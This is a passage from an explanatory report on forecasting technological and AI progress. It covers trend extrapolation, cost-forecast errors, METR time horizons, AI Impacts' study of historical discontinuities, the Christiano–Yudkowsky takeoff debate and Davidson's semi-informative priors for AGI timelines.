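The typical error is the square root of this, or K√(h + h²/n). With seven yearly changes, which require eight years of prices, a forecast one year ahead has a typical error of √(1 + 1/7) times the yearly noise K, or about 1.07K. The table gives the results for longer forecasts and for a longer record. The middle column includes Farmer and Lafond's correction, which is needed because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years.

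| Years ahead | Seven yearly changes | Seven yearly changes, with K also estimated | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.54 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 4.93 | 6.04 | 3.61 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of solar panels falls by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of 0.15 in log cost. A ten-year forecast based on only seven yearly changes, with no correction, would have a typical error of 0.74 in log cost, or a factor of about 2.1. The central forecast would be 37% of today's price, with a range of 18% to 77% within one typical error.

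More data reduces only the error in the estimated drift. Even with a perfect estimate, ten years of shocks would leave a typical error of 3.16 times the yearly noise. The error from the drift estimate equals the error from shocks when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and is larger for longer forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. They think this is because the shocks aren't independent: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well, although they had chosen the strength of the effect partly to produce that match. Typical errors in practice would therefore be about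 1.4 times as large as the figures in the table.

They also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier progress. The log cost of milk fell by about 0.02 a year, with yearly noise of 0.02, while the log cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with noise of 0.83. A rapid trend can still be a useful guide, but forecasts based on it need much wider margins of error.

The results also apply only to technologies that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. They used whatever data were available, and an abandoned technology is unlikely to have decades of price data. Their tests show how far to trust a trend of falling costs once it exists, but not how likely a new technology is to develop one. Some trends in their data do break, and the measured errors include those breaks.

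### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Solar and nuclear power both entered practical use in the 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells powered the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. Solar capacity cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents, about 2,330 times less. Over the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three.

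Official forecasters underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper, even after its cost had been falling for decades. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at more than 2,900 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. According to CleanTechnica's *Just The Facts* (2022), the average projection was 2.6% a year and none was higher than 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% in total at the average projected rate and by about 80% at the actual rate.

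In 2011, the technology writer Ramez Naam made one of the more optimistic forecasts of solar prices. His *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)* reports that the price in 2020 was less than half what he had expected and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010.

Extending the past trend would have been more accurate, though still too cautious. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which compounds to about 65% over a decade. The comparison is rough, because modules are only part of the cost of a solar installation. But a forecaster who expected 2.6% a year was predicting a sharp slowdown in a thirty-year trend, and needed a strong reason for it.

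Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power and were too optimistic. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded for lack of improvement. In both cases, the experts would have done better to pay more attention to past cost trends. That wouldn't have been possible in 1958, however, when neither technology had a trend to follow.

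### Experts against models

In 2021 Jing Meng of University College London and three colleagues published a more systematic comparison, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. It covered six energy technologies with both expert surveys and records of actual costs: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. The researchers generated forecasts from various past dates using four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

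Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. This is consistent with *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which notes that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the stated ranges too often.

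But the models and the experts both underestimated progress, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng's team suggest that climate policies and other social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six errors are not fully independent. The comparison also covers only one period and forecasts of no more than ten years, and the team warn against concluding that models are better in general. Expert judgement may be the only option for a technology so new that nobody has recorded its costs.

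### Extending AI's trends

The best-known success in extrapolating AI progress is a forecast about chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon had no such ratings to extend in 1957, and his forecast was thirty years too early.

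Russell and Norvig had an unusually easy task. They had thirty years of data and needed to predict only two years ahead. Chess also has one rating scale for people and machines, so they knew exactly which rating the programs had to reach. Forecasters remember their prediction because it came true, and we can't learn from one success how often similar forecasts fail.

The trend that forecasters discuss most for today's general-purpose systems is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour refers to the person's working time, and the system may finish in minutes.

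METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The growth rate depends on the starting year. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the full series from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

These differences have large effects on forecasts. The highest relevant horizon in METR's January table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. From there, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, in 14 months at the fastest of the three rates, 21 at the middle rate and 32 at the slowest.

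There are reasonable arguments for both the long and the short window. Farmer and Lafond found that cost forecasts became more accurate with more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. This favours using the full series if the underlying rate has stayed the same. But if progress in AI has sped up, including the early years makes the estimated rate too low. Someone who had started from GPT-4's horizon and assumed a doubling every 196 days would have expected a horizon of about 78 minutes by the release of GPT-5, little more than a third of what METR measured.

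The short window instead has too few yearly changes for Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, which works only with more than three. A series that starts in 2024 had about two by early 2026. Testing more systems between the first and the last helps to measure the noise but not the trend, because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. An unusually weak system at the start of the window or an unusually strong one at the end can therefore change the estimated doubling time considerably.

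The full time-horizon series was about seven years long in January 2026, the same length as the series in the worked example. If time horizons behaved like costs, a forecast three years ahead would have a typical error of at least twice the yearly noise, and probably more. But Farmer and Lafond tested only the unit costs of established products, and nobody has shown that time horizons behave the same way. A series this short can support a forecast for the next year or so, with wide margins of error. It is weak evidence about the next decade, and it can't show whether the faster growth since 2024 is a lasting change or a run of good years.

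The measurements have problems too. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, so the doubling times from January are probably slightly too short. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. METR needs longer tasks to find out whether the trend continues beyond 16 hours, which is what forecasters most want to know.

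Other AI tests also stop being useful. Systems often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and test questions leak into the data that developers use to train new systems. A test that lasts two years can't provide the long record that made the cost forecasts work. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several imperfect indicators together, including time horizons, private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

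### From a score to an ability

We can use even a perfectly steady trend to predict when an event will happen only if we know which value on the scale corresponds to that event. We often know this value for costs. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival to solar modules whose price started at a third of theirs and, on average, stayed constant. If solar prices fell by 10% a year, they would match the rival's after about 11 years. But because of random shocks to prices, there would be only an even chance that solar was cheaper at that date.

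No such value marks the arrival of AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that there are no metrics for progress towards targets as broad as human-level AI. A forecaster who uses time horizons must decide how long a task an AI has to complete, and how reliably, before it can replace a programmer. Kokotajlo's recent change to this threshold was enough by itself to move his forecast date, and we can't determine the right threshold from the trend. Moravec faced the same difficulty when he extrapolated computer power.

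The choice of what to measure can also change the apparent rate of progress. Brundage notes that the best result on an ordinary computer may differ greatly from the best result on the world's largest cluster, and that a result means less if engineers have carefully adjusted the system to the task. He cites Grace's 2013 study of several areas of computing, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware had. Someone who tracked only hardware would have missed a third to a half of the combined improvement.

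Progress on separate tests also doesn't guarantee a single system that can do everything the tests measure. Brundage gives the example of a customer service worker whose job requires both language and perception. One AI system may be excellent at language and another at interpreting images, but an employer can't automate the job until someone combines both abilities in one working system. Each ability could pass the human level years before that happens, and neither trend would show how long the combination will take.

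## How often has progress jumped suddenly?

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that no single advance will put progress far ahead of it. Grace and her co-authors at AI Impacts studied sudden jumps in progress to find out how often that assumption had failed for other technologies, and what AI researchers should therefore expect.

AI Impacts started from advances that someone suspected were sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. For each one, it chose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and collected historical data. It then compared each new data point with the value expected from the earlier rate of progress. In its example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity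 is 95 years.

If a measure grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with doublings. Suppose it had been doubling every ten years and then grew eightfold in five. That is 30 years' progress in five, or a discontinuity of 25 years.

The researchers call a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equals at least 100. They call it robust if, in their judgement, it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. A jump can be large without being robust. Balloon flights in 1784 and 1803 were jumps of 1,032 and 1,693 years in the altitude reached by human-made objects, but the researchers list neither as both large and robust. When the earlier record is short, sparse or erratic, a big departure from the best-fitting line may mean little.

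AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities, which are jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Of these, 39 were large. Eighteen of the trends had no discontinuities. Some advances caused jumps in several trends, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The table lists these ten events with the size of the jump in years.

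| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
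| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

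*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, on average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, but that these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. Grace writes that the results made her think large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

### What caused the largest jumps

Some jumps happened because a technology had improved for years before it could compete. The Wright brothers' airplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But an airplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross nonstop. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, airplanes were about four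 times as fast as the fastest liner, so all the gains in airplane speed since 1903 showed up in the transatlantic record at once.

The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It flies without power for most of its journey, so it must be going very fast when its engines stop or it will fall short. Grace roughly calculates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest transatlantic aircraft in the data for 1945 flew at 288 knots, so any missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s had to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

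Two other jumps came from new science. Before 1945, chemists had taken about a thousand years to raise the power of explosives per kilogram from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes this jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, since there was no energy source of intermediate strength, and finds no obvious equivalent in AI. AI Impacts could not show a similar gain in destruction per dollar. The second jump was in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related ceramic did so above 90 kelvin.

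Other jumps depended more on what people wanted to build. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record the researchers knew of was about one mile, but they carried a small payload and wore out the gun's barrels. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun much earlier but had no reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship would be a good idea. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it. It later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

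### Famous advances that were not jumps

Penicillin did not cause a sudden jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. Deaths fell steeply around the time doctors introduced it, but they fell fastest slightly before it could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug known as the "magic bullet". According to Grace, penicillin was not much more effective than this drug in patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably completed their treatment. She and her colleagues tried to judge the total burden of treatment, including side effects, and found that it was already falling fast.

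The study includes only two trends in AI. One is the rating of the best chess program, which rose so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The other is the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to adopt its methods. AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet's result was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two earlier years of contests, too few to show much about normal progress.

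An advance can also change the rate of later progress. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggests that a jump may therefore signal more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

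Part of the link may come from how jumps are measured. Suppose a measure has data points ten years apart, and progress becomes ten times faster just after one of them. The next point will show 100 years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a 90-year jump even though the progress was spread over the whole decade.

### Jumps are more common in some measures than others

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they came to what people wanted from a technology. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but falls well short of the technology's whole purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes close to that purpose. AI Impacts also separated measures of products that people use from technical measures, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. "Other" in the table covers the remaining combinations, including measures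 of whole industries and of value for money.

| Type of measure | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 81% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 50% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 33% | none | 0.3 |
| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% | 0.6 |

A plausible reason for the difference is that when many engineers are competing to improve something, they have probably found the easy gains already. A quality that few people care about can stay far below what is possible until someone with enough money decides to push it, as Brunel did with ship size. Grace lists this as a question for future research, and the study did not measure how much effort had gone into each trend.

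The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The 16 product features include several overlapping records for tall structures, and the Pyramid of Djoser produced a large jump in three of them. The absence of large jumps in performance depends partly on a judgement about two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, which appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend for cotton cleaned per worker. The researchers thought this could easily reflect their ignorance of earlier machines, and they evidently left both gins out of the count.

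Some AI metrics resemble measures of performance, and others resemble features. A chess rating measures how well a program wins games, which is all a chess program is for. The share of photographs a program mislabels is nearly as direct a measure of image recognition. The number of parameters (the values a language model learns in training) is more like a feature, such as the size of a ship. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but people don't value parameters for their own sake.

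Most tests of today's general-purpose systems fall between these cases. Developers compete hard to raise scores on them, which should make jumps less likely. But customers want useful work, which is only loosely related to scores on exams or puzzles. If AI follows the pattern of the other technologies, jumps should be more common on individual tests than in the overall usefulness of AI systems.

### How far to trust the count

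The researchers looked for jumps where they expected to find them, so their counts probably exaggerate how common jumps are. But they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. They also had about fifty suggested jumps that they never fully investigated, according to AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020). One was the Haber process for making ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser. They first judged that it was not a jump, but withdrew that verdict after finding a complication in the data.

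Old records are sparse, and the researchers expected many small errors. In January 2023 AI Impacts added a note that its page on telecommunications contained uncorrected mistakes that probably did not affect its conclusion. Grace thinks closer work might change the list of ten events by one or two, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

A bigger problem is the choice of curve. The size of a jump depends on how progress would otherwise have continued, and the researchers usually assumed either steady yearly gains or steady percentage growth. On those assumptions, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had followed something closer to a hyperbola. A hyperbola steepens so quickly that it heads towards infinity at a definite date, in this case the late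 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warships had no jumps.

The hyperbola fits the earlier data better but would have been a terrible forecast. It predicted infinitely large ships in the 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. So the same ship can look like an extraordinary leap from a steady trend or like the last step of an accelerating trend that was about to end. AI forecasters also have to choose between trends, because a new system far above a steady trend may lie on an accelerating one.

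### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out how common jumps are in technologies that had not been chosen for their sudden progress. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged whether progress in each had jumped. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He judged the jump to be big in 12 technologies, or 24% of the sample.

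Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones. That would be four of 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. This is well below AI Impacts' figure of 32% of trends, as one would expect because his list was less selective. Excluding printing, which had a very early jump, he found that a technology's first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. From this he estimated that a technology that has a jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of it each year.

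A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two lists. Eight technologies appeared on both, and Sempere had judged seven of them to be plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three of those seven (about 43%). If this rate held for all 12 of Sempere's plausible big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies would have such discontinuities, which is close to his estimate. However, seven cases are far too few to settle the question.

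The team member also noted that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field has more chances to contain at least one jump, so the rate of jumps for a single technology should be lower. He thought it plausible that AI is better treated as a broad field. But many jumps within AI would matter little for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitical events.

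Sempere adjusted his figures for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance of the jump coming in any given year. He said that he had no principled method for this. Together, these figures imply only about a 3% chance of a jump in any given five years. Someone can therefore think it fairly likely that AI will jump at some point and still doubt that it will do so just as it reaches human level.

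### What happens around a breakthrough

Korzekwa's patterns help show what living through a jump is like, which its size on a graph doesn't. His best-supported pattern is that first versions barely work. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship, and Alcock and Brown ended their flight by crash-landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa's explanation is that engineers pursuing a difficult goal concentrate on the one quality it requires and neglect the others, then learn from the crude version how to build a practical one.

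Progress often speeds up once a crude version of a technology exists. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, that intensity doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Surgeons used the laser on eyes within 18 months of its invention.

Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one. Before anyone built a laser, explosive flashes developed during the Manhattan Project were far brighter than earlier lamps. His fourth pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. Engineers on the first Atlantic telegraph disagreed about how signals travel along a very long cable, and this disagreement eventually caused the telegraph to fail. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years.

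If AI follows these patterns, important new abilities will first appear in systems that perform them poorly, and those systems will then improve very quickly. A government or company would have some warning, but perhaps not much. The exception would be a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the first system it built could be powerful enough to be a global danger.

One reader objected that Korzekwa had drawn most of his examples from candidates for discontinuities. The reader said that computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually, and that AI might do the same. AI might also resemble large ships and buildings, where engineers mostly make bigger versions of what already exists. Korzekwa agreed that this was basically right, and that there might never be a clear "first version" of the AI that changes the world. But he noted that some of his examples, including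 penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities.

Another reader thought the method itself was wrong, because someone who is free to choose the technology, the period and the measure can find almost any pattern. On this view, a physicist in the early twentieth century could have learned much more about nuclear weapons from the masses of atoms than from the history of explosives. The physicist could have learned more about the bomb's power this way, but not how long it would take to build or whether its first version would be usable, which are the questions Korzekwa was trying to answer.

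### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual and sudden progress

The best-known argument about what this history implies for AI is between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and it continues an older one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and expected AI to develop gradually, as people built one invention on another over decades.

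Christiano argues in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He reasons that if a company could raise enough money to build an AI able to take over the world, another could have spent half as much six months earlier and earned enormous profits from a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay passage by passage in September 2021.

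Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful system has forerunners, but denies that they have nearly as much effect. His clearest example is the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction has almost vanished after 10,000 generations, but if they lead to 1,001, it is about 22,000 times as strong as when it began. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was doing 10% of its business.

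Yudkowsky relies most heavily on human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not had even a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as they can. He expects sudden changes mainly in qualities that nobody is trying to improve. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a vast range of new abilities.

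AI Impacts' results give Christiano some support, since features jumped much more often than performance did. But the comparison includes only six performance trends, and the method favours him because it can detect a jump only in something that people could already measure. The researchers' record of airspeeds begins with the Wright brothers in 1903, so the invention of the airplane cannot appear in it as a jump. If AGI is new in the same sense, a smooth record on older tests is weaker evidence about it.

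The two also disagree about why small teams succeed. Christiano thinks the Wright brothers could get ahead because early airplanes were worth little, so few people were competing to build them. AI is already a large industry, and he expects its progress to become less jumpy as it grows. Yudkowsky replies that research groups often stop benefiting from extra people beyond about 50. He also offers a counterexample from a large laboratory, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected.

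In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger asked the others to imagine an alien in 1800 announcing that new physics would let people build bombs able to destroy cities. He argued that people could learn almost nothing about how powerful those bombs could be from the history of boats and buildings, because that would depend on the physics, just as the power of AGI depends on how intelligence works. He compared relying on the base rate to entering a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

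Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that base rates still gave a sensible starting point. If one technology in twenty had a sudden, large effect, he would start with a 5% chance for the next one and adjust it as he learned more. Learning that a bomb used entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise the figure, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Richard Ngo added that great leaps of insight have historically been rare, which makes it more likely that AGI will come by a route that doesn't need one.

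Shah's approach is better unless the forecaster understands how the technology works, in which case Bensinger's is better. Nobody in the discussion could show whether AGI will be a scaled-up version of present AI or something different in kind, so most of the disagreement remained. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to Shah's view. It rates the default chance of a particular large jump as quite low and finds the arguments that AGI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

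### Has AI itself jumped?

Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He says it broke the trend in computer Go even though it added little to existing AI techniques. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked whether the introduction of neural networks would be noticeable on a graph of chess programs over time. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in chess ratings, but a jump equal to five years of progress would have been too small to count as one.

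In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view for the most general kind of AI research, in which DeepMind had invested heavily. One such result can't refute the claim that progress is usually gradual, but it would count against the idea that heavy investment prevents jumps.

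Whether GPT-3 was a sudden jump depends on the measure. Sempere suggested that it might have been a discontinuity for language models. Others replied that OpenAI had built a larger model because earlier ones had improved predictably with size, and that GPT-3 continued that pattern in how well it predicted text. One of them added that it could still have been a jump in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code. He doubted it, but nobody in the exchange had a long record of those abilities to check.

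METR's time horizons offer a more recent test. GPT-5's horizon was about nine months ahead of the trend projected from GPT-4's with the doubling time of 196 days, and developers had built up this lead over more than two years of releases. This falls far short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

But that standard is very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply it by about 400,000. A moderate discontinuity would require AI to go almost at once from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about 200 working years. Even a secret project with vast resources might not qualify. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined an American project that had spent $1 trillion when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. He calculated that the project would be slightly less than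 four years ahead, given how fast developers were then increasing computing power.

A lead of four years, or even one, could matter enormously if AI were close to doing most human work. So the lack of ten-year jumps in AI doesn't mean that governments or companies would have time to react. As with the transatlantic airplane, years of steady gains might also have little effect and then all matter at once, if employers can't use an AI system without supervision until it is reliable enough. People who tracked its reliability would have some chance of seeing this coming, as they could have done with missiles.

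## How long do ambitious technical goals take to reach?

A forecaster with no trend to extend can still ask how long people usually take to build what they set out to build. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used such times to estimate the probability of AGI. He counts programs as AGI only if they match people at nearly every cognitive task and cost no more than human workers.

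Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They have never heard of Deep Blue or language models, so they must rely on general knowledge of how research projects turn out. Davidson offers the resulting estimate as a starting point that evidence about AI itself should then raise or lower.

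### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an observer who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had already seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. If the observer instead divided sunrises by days, they would be certain of a fourth sunrise after seeing only three, and they would give any event that has never happened a probability of zero.

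If each year since 1956 counts as a trial at developing AGI, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

But the rule gives a 50% chance of success before the first trial, when the only observations are the two imaginary ones. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth, counting each year as a trial, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Even Herbert Simon allowed twenty years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%, and if each trial is two years, it falls to 83%.

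The early optimism also distorts later forecasts, because Laplace's rule counts only the failures so far as reason for doubt. Davidson finds the same mistake in the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By that reasoning, a building finished a month ago will probably come down in about another month. But we already know that most buildings last much longer, and that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

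### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The trial definition is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first unit. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence, roughly when serious work began. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the forecaster's estimate falls below the first-trial probability as failures accumulate.

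If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v and there have been n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. If N is instead 100, the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100. After a century of failure, it falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson thinks that setting v to 0.1 lowers the chance too much, because the failures were not very surprising, and that setting it to 10 lowers the chance too little after a century of them. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

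Davidson's usual start-time is 1956, but he also tries 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and dates as early as 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gives a chance of about 3% by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start.

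These choices matter less when the first-trial probability is low, because a forecaster who didn't expect quick success learns little when it doesn't happen. The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

He thinks the most informative class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a goal as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. He includes AGI because it has been an aim of AI research from the start and because some forty organisations were working on it.

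Davidson lists eleven successes and points to major advances in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, transport, communication, information and energy. The median success took 75 years. With one virtual success, a first-year probability of 1/N gives an even chance of success within N − 1 years, so a 75-year median corresponds to 1/76. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, or about an even chance within 50 years. His conservative estimate is 1/300, or a 25% chance within 100 years, because the list omits failures and AGI may be unusually hard. He also sets a lower bound of 1/3,000, since he thinks it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim within 100 years.

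Davidson uses the next class to guard against excessive optimism. He supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If he gave each a high chance of success, he would have to expect several to arrive every decade, which seems absurd. He expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in ten years, which gives an upper bound of 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 would lower the bound to 1/300. He puts little trust in either number because he finds it hard to make this argument cleanly.

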